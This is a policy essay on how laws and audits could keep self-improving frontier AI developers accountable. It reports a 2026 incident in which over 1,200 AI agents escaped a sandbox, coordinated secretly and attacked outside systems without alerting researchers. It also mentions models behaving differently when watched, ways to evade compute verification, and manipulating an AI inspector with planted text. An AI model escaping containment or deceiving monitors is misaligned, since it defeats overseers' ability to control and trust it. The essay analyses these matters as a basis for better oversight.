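The EU has a good answer to part of this problem. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) summarises the European Commission's position that anything the original provider does after the start of the large pretraining run belongs to the same model's life and is "never a new model". A provider therefore cannot shed its duties by continually updating the model. A separate compute rule applies to outsiders who modify it. California similarly adds the compute for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold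 by splitting the work into stages. Developers also save copies of the weights during training, so an inspector could ask for a frozen copy to test.

These answers suit one model that a company keeps improving better than they suit a line of successors. If a model designs its replacement and writes much of the training data, the new model may acquire many of the old one's habits even if it starts from random weights. SB 53 counts the compute used to further train "a preceding foundation model", but does not mention the compute an older model uses to produce data for a newer one. An investigator would need records for the whole line to trace a flaw to its origin, and the duty to publish a report on each released model does not guarantee that such records exist.

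### Danger begins at release

A model that can do AI research is useful to its developer before any customer sees it, and the internal version may be the more dangerous one. Kwon and Casper note that companies often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which they have trained to comply with any request. Companies can also give an internal model permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) compare this access to a company insider's and warn that someone who compromised a research agent with such access could subtly influence future AI systems.

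It is unclear how far EU law covers such use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". The drafters probably meant models still under development, but the wording also covers a finished model that a company does not release and uses for AI research, which is the most important case for self-improvement.

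Other parts of the Act support the opposite reading. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its own use, and a general-purpose model comes within its scope once someone builds it into such a system. The main exemption, which Kwon and Casper consider narrow, is for systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a book chapter, sets out the arguments on both sides and treats the question as open. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

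Some EU duties begin before a model reaches the market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP of training compute, or of expecting it to, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The detailed report on a model is due only when the provider places it on the market. Until then, the authorities must rely mainly on the company's general safety framework.

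The American state laws are more explicit. They define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so developers can wait until release to publish the transparency report, but they add separate duties for internal use. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must explain how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight inside the company. Every three months, the developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

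New York adopted these duties almost word for word in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the quarterly summaries match. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also contains them, with some differences in detail.

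| Law | Covers internal use? | What the authority receives about it | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Disputed | General safety framework; notice that a model has reached 10^25 FLOP or soon will | Duty applies throughout the model's life |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Within 15 days |
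| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | Summary every three months, or on another schedule that the authority accepts | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | Summary every three months, or on another schedule that the authority accepts | Within 72 hours |

All three state laws leave "extensively" undefined. They also give the authority a summary of the company's assessment without the underlying test results, so an official who doubts the summary has little to check it against. Illinois will improve on this from 2028, when an independent auditor must receive unredacted materials. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires such an audit. But the Illinois auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act, including the framework the developer wrote for itself, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework could pass.

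Regulators in other industries routinely act before a product reaches the market. Kwon and Casper mention the American nuclear regulator, which keeps inspectors on site, and the Food and Drug Administration, which receives trial protocols before a drug company begins testing and results while the tests continue. Lawmakers could therefore stop assuming that danger begins at release, and the three states have partly done so. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill of September 2025, would let officials demand code, data and weights, but its enforcement provisions still apply only once a developer releases a system.

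### Training compute tracks capability

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The three state laws set their threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The European Commission chose compute because it combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number that providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

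Better algorithms make the proxy less accurate. Suppose that they become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer needs only a third as much compute for the same capability. After two years it needs a ninth, and

10^25 ÷ (3 × 3) ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

A model trained with this amount could do what a 10^25 FLOP model did two years earlier, but the presumption of systemic risk would not apply to it. Similarly, a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would match an earlier model that was above the American threshold.

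If AI research assistants doubled the pace of this progress, efficiency would rise ninefold each year. After two years, a developer would need only 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the 10^23 at which the Commission begins to treat a language model as general-purpose. These rates are illustrative, but they show why a fixed threshold becomes outdated faster when AI speeds up research. The threshold would become ten times too high in just over two years at the lower rate and in about one year at the higher rate.

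The compute a model uses while it answers does not count either. A developer can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or by running many copies on the same problem, neither of which adds to the model's training compute.

These problems matter less at the frontier. A leading company that finds a more efficient method normally uses it to build a more capable model rather than a cheaper version of last year's, so its best models stay well above the threshold. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 FLOP, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. If regulators use the threshold to find the leading developers, it will therefore probably include too many models but miss few important ones.

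The threshold works worst for companies some distance behind the frontier. A smaller company using efficient methods could stay below the threshold and still reach a capability that had worried regulators two years earlier. Even if it crossed the threshold, most of SB 53's duties would not apply to it unless its annual revenue exceeded $500 million. California's legislators anticipated this and wrote in the law that models behind the frontier may in future pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

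The compute threshold is not difficult to change. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions, though only the legislature can act on its advice. A federal executive order that sets up a voluntary regime for frontier models specifies no figure and leaves the choice to the director of the National Security Agency.

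Finding a better measure than compute is harder. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, and the Commission may use them in future. But a company can calculate compute before training, while it learns a benchmark score only afterwards. Benchmarks also stop being informative once models do very well on them. By early 2026 this had happened to most of the tests Anthropic used to judge whether its models could work autonomously.

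### Testers can keep up with developers

Anthropic appears to have finished training two more models during METR's 11 weeks there, going by the dates in The Indian Express. METR included unreleased models in its estimate, so its findings were still current when published. But METR was measuring the general pace of progress. A full safety assessment of each model would have been more work, and Anthropic would have trained more models in the meantime.

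METR's earlier review of Anthropic's evidence on automated research shows the delay more clearly. The official review of Anthropic's risk report, dated February, began on 6 March 2026. METR gave Anthropic its finished versions on 27 April, more than seven weeks later, and published in May. The conclusions in METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) applied to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that Anthropic already had.

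The state laws set even longer intervals. Developers must review their frameworks once a year and send summaries every three months, and Illinois will require one audit a year. In February 2026, Ball estimated that new models used to appear every six to nine months, but had appeared every three to four months since reasoning models arrived. In his more cautious scenario for automated research, noticeably better models appear every one or two months. At that pace, a yearly audit would cover six to twelve generations of models, and a quarterly summary could cover three.

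A government could, however, keep development from getting ahead of testing by forbidding a company to train or use its next model until testers have finished with the current one. This would delay the company and could help a competitor in another country, so the objection to it is mainly economic and political. Testers can also work faster by using AI to write and run their tests. Auditors who check a company's procedures, as those in Illinois will, do not have to start again with every model.

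But some tests can't be sped up, such as observing how people use a system over several weeks. And if an AI system writes the tests and grades the answers, officials depend on a system much like the one they are checking, and it may have the same blind spots.

### People can see and explain what happened

A duty to report incidents is useful only if somebody at the company notices them. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident. New York's 72-hour period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. An article in the National Law Review argues that most AI governance similarly depends on a person being able to observe a system, evaluate it and intervene. For example, the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology lists the ability to shut down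 or modify a system among its safety measures.

This premise failed at OpenAI in July 2026, when more than 1,200 AI agents in a test environment broke out of their sandbox, the isolated space meant to contain them. They coordinated on an improvised message board and attacked outside systems, apparently to pass a test. No agent alerted a researcher. OpenAI did not detect the attack until one of the targets, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, began to track it.

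According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If the incident was reportable and California's reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI had until 4 August to report it, about three weeks after the attack ended.

The incident may not have been reportable. Under SB 53, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, not of deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the incident qualifies.

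This was not a case of self-improvement, because the agents were not building a successor, but companies give similar agents access to their research systems, where a failure could be harder to notice. Hugging Face had a strong reason to investigate an attack on its own computers. If an agent altered the training data or the tests for a company's next model, outsiders would have no break-in to investigate. Only the company's staff could find the change, and its effects might appear months later in a different model.

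The incident also gives some grounds for optimism. METR reported in August 2026, after a brief independent investigation, that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened from these written records, which human conspirators rarely leave in such quantity. OpenAI missed the attack because nobody was monitoring the records closely enough. Better monitoring would help, as long as what agents write remains a fair guide to what they do. That may not last, since advanced models can sometimes tell when they are being watched and behave differently.

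Explaining what a model can do is a separate problem, and METR's May 2026 review shows how weak such explanations can be. Anthropic wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its harness and tools.

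The most sceptical possible answer was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49%. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR found that the company had counted this missing response as a no. METR saw only summaries of the conversations. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but warned that employees may be more reluctant to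 report a high risk in a conversation than on a form.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had tested the model itself and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. A model that never leaves the company has no record of public use, so an authority would have to rely on the company's own evidence and any tests that it was allowed to run.

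METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. The company could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not, and it removed nothing. METR advised Anthropic to track more direct signs of acceleration, such as algorithmic efficiency and spending on research, and by November METR had seen internal data on both. The evidence had improved considerably within six months, but only because Anthropic chose to provide it.

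### Why frontier developers may be easier to regulate than most companies

In some respects, frontier AI is an unusually easy industry to regulate. Lessig's imaginary state of Boral lost control of gambling when the casinos moved their servers abroad. A frontier training run is harder to move because it needs a huge data centre, many scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Few companies can afford this, and their executives are public figures. According to Crowell & Moring, the three state laws also apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based.

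Officials also have several ways to learn about these companies. From January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement to develop or operate a frontier model in Illinois. California protects certain employees who report dangers. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and listed companies must disclose significant risks to their investors. Little of this applies to ordinary software, because a small team can write it anywhere and distribute it under a false name.

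Of the four conditions for regulability, this case mostly supports the existence of a responsible party. How long that advantage lasts depends on what limits self-improvement. If progress continues to require large experiments, the companies that lead it will remain few and easy to find. If software can improve itself quickly on a fixed stock of chips, many smaller companies could develop capabilities that now require a giant one, and regulators could find it harder to know whom to regulate.

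Regulators may know who runs a company without knowing what its models are doing. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research AI systems perform, how much compute companies give to AI-directed experiments, or how much AI-generated ideas contribute to model improvements. Ball, writing before Illinois passed its law, criticised SB 53 and the RAISE Act for providing no way to verify that a company follows its own safety framework. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, he wrote, people argued online about its compliance. The penalties are also small. Latham & Watkins give the maximum in Illinois as $1 million for a first violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

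Legislators could remove most of these obstacles. They could define what counts as extensive internal use, require developers to compare each model with the last version they assessed, raise the fines and give officials access to the test results behind the summaries. A law could even reduce the secrecy around METR's November study by letting an authority examine the redacted evidence in confidence. California already keeps the summaries on internal use out of its public records.

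Even an authority with full access would face some difficulties. METR had internal data but could estimate Anthropic's acceleration only within a wide range. A legal limit on acceleration would be hard to enforce if experts could not tell whether a company had exceeded it. Officials also have no reliable way to test how a model will behave if the model can detect the test.

It is also hard to write a standard that stays useful. Ball opposes detailed safety standards for now because he doubts that officials could write ones that improve on current practice. He also expects advanced AI to change what such standards could achieve and what they should require. His argument is reasonable for rules about how to build a model safely, since the methods may change several times a year. It is much weaker against requiring companies to report how much of their research is led by AI. Anthropic voluntarily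 published such a figure in September 2026, and a legislature could require all frontier developers to calculate it the same way.

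## What could keep self-improving frontier developers answerable to the public?

California, New York and Illinois let each large developer write its own safety framework, so the developer decides what to do when its AI systems begin to speed up its research. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this case. Accounts differ on whether the company passed it in autumn 2026 or only came close.

### Anthropic's threshold

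Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company intends to handle dangerous capabilities, defines its AI self-improvement threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". A few days before METR published its November study, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" this definition, Ball reported in Hyperdimensional. The disclosure was in an amendment to its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, adds that Anthropic was still evaluating its data and had not yet found that any current model crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed it.

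They could disagree even if they accepted the same evidence, because the phrase specifies neither a rate nor a baseline. If "dramatically" meant a doubling, Anthropic would fall short of the threshold compared with research done without AI, but would roughly reach it compared with its own earlier pace. No outsider can settle the question, since Anthropic wrote the threshold, holds the evidence and announces the result. The company also conceded in the filing that it had not always noticed an acceleration promptly and might be slow to notice one again.

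Crossing the threshold might not change much. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, and describes the new version as a plan the company can rewrite at any time. Anthropic now intends to publish risk reports every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, can veto large advances in capability. However, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

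Zvi also concludes from the S-1 that self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does. Anthropic's position is coherent, since a company that stops alone may not slow anyone else. But it means that Anthropic's own rules will not hold it back when its rivals keep going, which is the main argument for rules that bind every frontier developer.

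The share offering adds some accountability. Investors can sue an American company over material misstatements in its S-1, whereas a voluntary safety policy gives outsiders little to sue over. But securities law protects people who lose money on shares, and does not require a company to make its models safe.

### Measuring how much research AI does

An authority that wanted to judge such thresholds for itself would need comparable figures from every developer. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics. Several are meant to reveal the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

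Suppose a company's researchers can properly review 1,000 AI-written changes a week, and its AI systems produce that many. A year later, better tools let the researchers review 2,000 changes a week, but the systems produce 3,000. The company can truthfully report that it has doubled its oversight capacity, even though 1,000 changes a week now go into use without review.

Some of the metrics track how much of the work AI does, such as the number of human researchers, how a company divides its compute, and the share of its research budget that goes to capital rather than people. Others track whether people are keeping up. They include how researchers spend their time, what permissions AI systems hold, how often companies use AI in high-stakes decisions, and how often an AI system subverts the research process. Chan and colleagues want people to read the metrics together because each is weak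 alone. For example, it would be a serious warning if a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more defects in AI-generated work.

Figures on compute could also help settle a dispute about METR's study. METR was confident that growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Ball replied in Hyperdimensional that AI systems use inference compute (the computing power that runs finished models) to write code, design experiments and produce training data. He said every frontier company has expanded this compute enormously since METR's baseline period. If he is right, much of Anthropic's acceleration came from spending on chips, and progress would slow if that spending did. Outsiders could test this if companies reported how much compute their research agents use.

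Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Confidentiality would address many commercial objections, but totals could hide how far one company is ahead of the others. If AI led 26% of research on average across five companies, each might be at 26%, or four might be at 10% and the fifth at 90%. A regulator would therefore need each company's figure, even if it published only the average.

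The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has a longer list of things it would like companies to publish. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) make 23 recommendations in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*. They want companies to report, for example, how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI rather than by people, how often people review each type of task, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. They argue that the public interest in a company's research automation outweighs commercial concerns, but they oppose a legal duty to disclose it. They would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave.

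It seems unwise to rely on developers to disclose these figures voluntarily. Anthropic volunteered for METR's study but then redacted most of the best evidence. Requiring developers to report the figures confidentially to a government body would inform officials without revealing the figures to competitors.

One federal bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act of June 2026, would require reports on models that a company uses only internally. Fist and colleagues quote the bill as covering a model that "when unprompted" has shown that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. This wording is a problem because companies normally instruct their research agents to do research, and could argue that an agent automating most of their work on request has done nothing unprompted.

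### Evaluators and auditors

Someone independent has to check the figures a company reports, especially if the company doesn't release its best models. Field (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at AI companies and universities in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*. Of the 20 who clearly discussed what companies would do with models capable of AI research, only four expected a public release.

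In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. This was the first of three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the only one Anthropic committed to taking alone. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment. Ball supports requiring the largest companies to have outside evaluators work inside them.

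Embedded evaluators can look at models, records and decisions during the work, instead of receiving a summary months later. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic, the closest thing to a trial, produced better evidence than any company's public report, but METR was there by invitation and could not make the company change anything. For embedded evaluation to work as regulation, a law would have to guarantee access and require evaluators to report serious findings to an authority that can act on them.

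Government staff could do this work too. Fist and colleagues want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, at least $84 million a year and to let it post staff inside frontier companies. These staff could report commercial secrets to their superiors without making them public. But they might become too close to the companies, especially if they hoped to work there later. Fist and colleagues also want CAISI to support the companies' safety research through direct contracts, which would give it influence but also make it a partner of the companies it watches.

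Ball himself prefers private audits under public supervision, as he wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026. He compares current AI law to a rule that companies must publish their accounts but need not have anyone check them. In finance, private firms check the accounts against standards written by a private non-profit body, and a federal regulator oversees the arrangement. Ball puts the average audit fee at less than 0.1% of a company's revenue, a figure he got mostly by having OpenAI's Codex analyse regulatory filings.

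Even that small percentage would pay for a lot of auditing at a frontier developer. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. A 0.1% fee would raise about $67 million a year, roughly four-fifths of the yearly budget that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI.

The comparison with accounting also reveals two weaknesses. The audited company pays the auditor, an arrangement that failed badly at the energy company Enron in 2001. More importantly, financial auditors have detailed accounting standards to apply. AI has no agreed equivalent, and Ball thinks it is too early for officials to write one. Until one exists, an auditor can check only whether a company follows its own plan. That would still be useful because it would stop a company from quietly ignoring its promises, but it would not make a company with a poor plan any safer.

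### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed attaching legal duties to the company rather than to each model. The law would apply to a company based on characteristics such as its annual spending on AI research. Its duties could then cover training, security and internal use, whichever model was involved.

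Regulating the company suits self-improvement well because a regulator would not need to decide when a continually changing model had become a new one, or whether a better harness counted as a modification. The rules would also cover the company before it had released anything.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, shows what can go wrong when a law's coverage depends on the model. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train, are offered to third parties, and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. It would therefore not cover a new model, which has no revenue from the previous year, or a model used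 only inside the company. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing. It probably would not have applied to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test of an unreleased model and which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced.

Another weakness is the fine for defying an emergency order, which is at most $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter, so if most of that came from one model, paying the fine would cost far less than switching the model off. Zvi's *AI #179 Part 2* makes the same point and concludes that compliance would depend on a court's power to enforce the order, or on other government pressure.

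Rules based on the company also have a gap, because a small developer with very efficient methods could make a dangerous model while spending too little to be covered. If self-improvement no longer requires large experiments, the law would also need a test based on capability.

### Keeping people in control of the next model

Ball wants laws worldwide to keep people in actual control of AI development, which would set one firm limit on how companies use AI in research. Anthropic currently takes a similar view. According to UA.News, the company does not expect it could safely let Claude design and build the next generation of frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and it is considering a policy change to preserve human control.

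A ban on letting AI systems set their own research agendas or design their own successors would cause little disruption if adopted early. Sarma and colleagues found in October 2026 that no disclosed system does either, so the ban would not stop anything that a company admits to doing.

Human control is hard to define in a way that an inspector can check. A law could require a named person to approve each research goal, training run and change to an AI system's permissions. But a manager with 200 requests to approve in an eight-hour day would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The AI would in practice be making the decisions, even though the company had all the required signatures.

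An inspector could look at how long approvals take and how often the manager refuses. A better test would be to plant errors among the requests and count how many the manager catches, as airport authorities do when they send fake weapons through baggage screening. Chan and colleagues propose a related check, in which a company reviews past work to see how well its oversight performed, though they rate it among the metrics that take the most effort.

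Some critics of self-improvement want to go further and forbid companies to use AI to help develop better AI. Ball objects that this would also stop safety research, since every frontier company relies on AI to monitor its agents, protect its computers and study how its models work. Fist and colleagues describe an Anthropic project on an open problem in AI safety, in which AI models improved performance by 97% and two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. This is one project by a company with an interest in the result, but it is some evidence that safety research would lose a lot under a complete ban.

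Exempting safety research would not fully solve the problem. Ball notes that research on alignment and on how models work can also make them more capable. A company could therefore label much of its ordinary research as safety work. The requirement for human control avoids disputes over what counts as safety research, because it covers who makes the decisions and lets companies use AI in any kind of research.

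### Safety cases before large training runs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. A similar rule for AI would bar a developer from starting a large training run until an authority had accepted its safety case. The burden of proof would be on the developer, so poor evidence would be enough to stop the run.

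A developer can make the argument in two main ways, by claiming either that the new model will be too weak to cause a catastrophe or that it will be capable enough but the company's safeguards will contain it. Self-improvement undermines both claims. The first is already hard to support for automated research, where Anthropic had to fall back on a staff survey. If AI systems helped design the safeguards, the authority would also have to ask how far it could trust those systems.

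A developer that writes a safety case before training also has to predict the model's capabilities from those of smaller or earlier models. These predictions are least reliable when progress is speeding up. One remedy is to approve training on the condition that the developer forecasts the model's capabilities at several points in the run, tests saved copies of the model at each point, and stops if the model exceeds the forecast.

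Reviews would also take time. If a training run takes a month or two and an authority spent seven weeks reviewing each one, as METR did with Anthropic's evidence, development might take about twice as long. Supporters could see the delay as a benefit, but it would make foreign competition a much more serious objection. An authority could reduce the delay by approving a programme of runs within agreed limits and reviewing only those that went beyond them.

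### Pacing the frontier

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". According to Field, the signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and Anthropic's chief executive and co-founders, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

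The letter doesn't specify what "pacing" would involve, but Fist and colleagues propose a conditional plan for it. CAISI would work with companies and outside experts to identify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute into safety research, protection against the new dangers, or useful applications of existing models. Capabilities could still improve much faster than they do today.

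The plan depends heavily on the thresholds. Fist and colleagues give examples such as an AI system finding a practical way to break a widely used encryption method, or designing an effective biological weapon that is cheap to make. These are far clearer than "dramatically accelerated progress", but an AI could greatly accelerate research without doing either. Field's interviewees were divided over thresholds for a similar reason. A precise threshold is easier to enforce but fits an uncertain risk less well.

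Voluntary reallocation is also a weak response to a severe risk. Fist and colleagues want to keep the companies commercially viable and avoid creating a regulator that others could misuse. But a company that believes its business depends on self-improvement will need a strong incentive to move its best researchers elsewhere, and the plan does not yet specify one.

Amodei's second and third steps were coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Companies that agree to slow down together could violate competition law, so the government would probably have to take part. An American slowdown would also favour Chinese developers unless they slowed down too. Fist and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States use its talks with China to develop common guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement.

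Neither country would have much reason to trust the other's claims. Fist and colleagues describe four methods that might allow inspectors to check how a data centre uses its chips without learning its secrets.

| Method | How it works | How a country or company might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices in the data centre record power use, which differs between training a model and running one | Make training look like ordinary use, or tamper with the meters |
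| Verification in the chip | Secure hardware confirms certain facts about the code that the chip is running | Exploit the limits of current chips, which can confirm only a few facts |
| Spot checks | Inspectors have a small random sample of the work run again and compare the results | Do the forbidden work on chips that inspectors do not know about |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines secret records, reports only whether there was a breach, and then wipes its memory | Plant text in the records that manipulates the inspector |

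Spot checks can work with small samples. If a company hides forbidden training in 300 jobs, inspectors who rerun a random 1% of all jobs have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one of the 300. Inspectors also need to know where all the important chips are, because they cannot sample work from a data centre that nobody has declared.

A limit on automated research would be harder to verify than a limit on training runs, even though automated research is what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" are worried about. A power meter might reveal a large training run, but research agents write code and design experiments on inference compute, as Ball pointed out. On the meter, a thousand of these agents could look much like a thousand customers asking for help with their own software.

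None of the four methods is ready for use. By optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technical side of AI verification. Fist and colleagues want CAISI and the industry to lead a consortium that would build test facilities, fund prizes and construct a fully verifiable data centre. They warn that without better technology, governments would have to rely on intrusive inspections or shut data centres down, and that pacing could become a euphemism for a pause.

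Funding this research has a stronger case than any other proposal for pacing, because it commits nobody to a slowdown and governments could not enforce one internationally without the research. The main risk is that the funding comes too late. A government that waits for clear evidence of runaway self-improvement may have only months left to build the equipment.

### The FRONTIER Act and the White House Accord

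At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring frontier developers to report on or limit self-improvement. The closest bill was the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), developers' duties would depend on their size and include independent audits.

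The original bill would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It largely copies New York's duties on internal use and its 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, but the risk summaries would go to the Department of Commerce. Unlike the state laws, it includes a power to order an emergency shutdown. After a first look, Zvi objected that enforcement would rest with one Commerce official. If the official did nothing, the states could not step in, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting.

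Trahan has since begun to rewrite the bill. On 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not published the full text by the end of the month. The new version would add disclosure and audit requirements specifically for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report summarised in Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

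Industry groups prefer a single national rule. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is a weak argument for overriding frontier laws, because they apply mainly to a few very large companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected to a proposed three-year bar on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection is particularly strong if self-improvement speeds up, since Congress would have to respond faster than usual.

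AI companies are also trying to shape the federal law. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, and Zvi considered the draft stronger in some ways and weaker in others. It would have overridden significant parts of state law. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that it also made it extremely hard for the federal government to block the development or release of a dangerous model. Amodei replied by listing actions that he thought showed the company's good faith, including its support for SB 53 and its delay of Mythos. Companies know things that legislators need to learn, so their involvement is not improper in itself. But a developer has far too much control over the outcome if it helps write the standard, measures its own progress against it and can redact the evidence.

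The White House has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police" AI development. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The accord could give companies some practice with outside audits, but as with Anthropic's pledge to pause, a company can withdraw when keeping its word becomes expensive.

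Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then will lapse, so someone will have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes most bills need there, and Trump can veto what they pass. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that members of both parties support compulsory rules for frontier developers, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

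## Can an open-weight model improve itself outside the laboratory that made it?

Audits, safety cases and embedded evaluators all require a company that an authority can find. If an open-weight model can improve itself on computers outside the laboratory that made it, the people who run it may have no safety framework and no auditor. Open-weight models can already do this to a limited extent. How much they improve depends on which part of the system they try to change.

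The cheapest way for a model to improve itself is to improve the harness, instructions and memory around it without changing its weights. A more demanding way is to train further on data it generates. The most expensive is to plan and carry out the training of a successor that starts from random weights.

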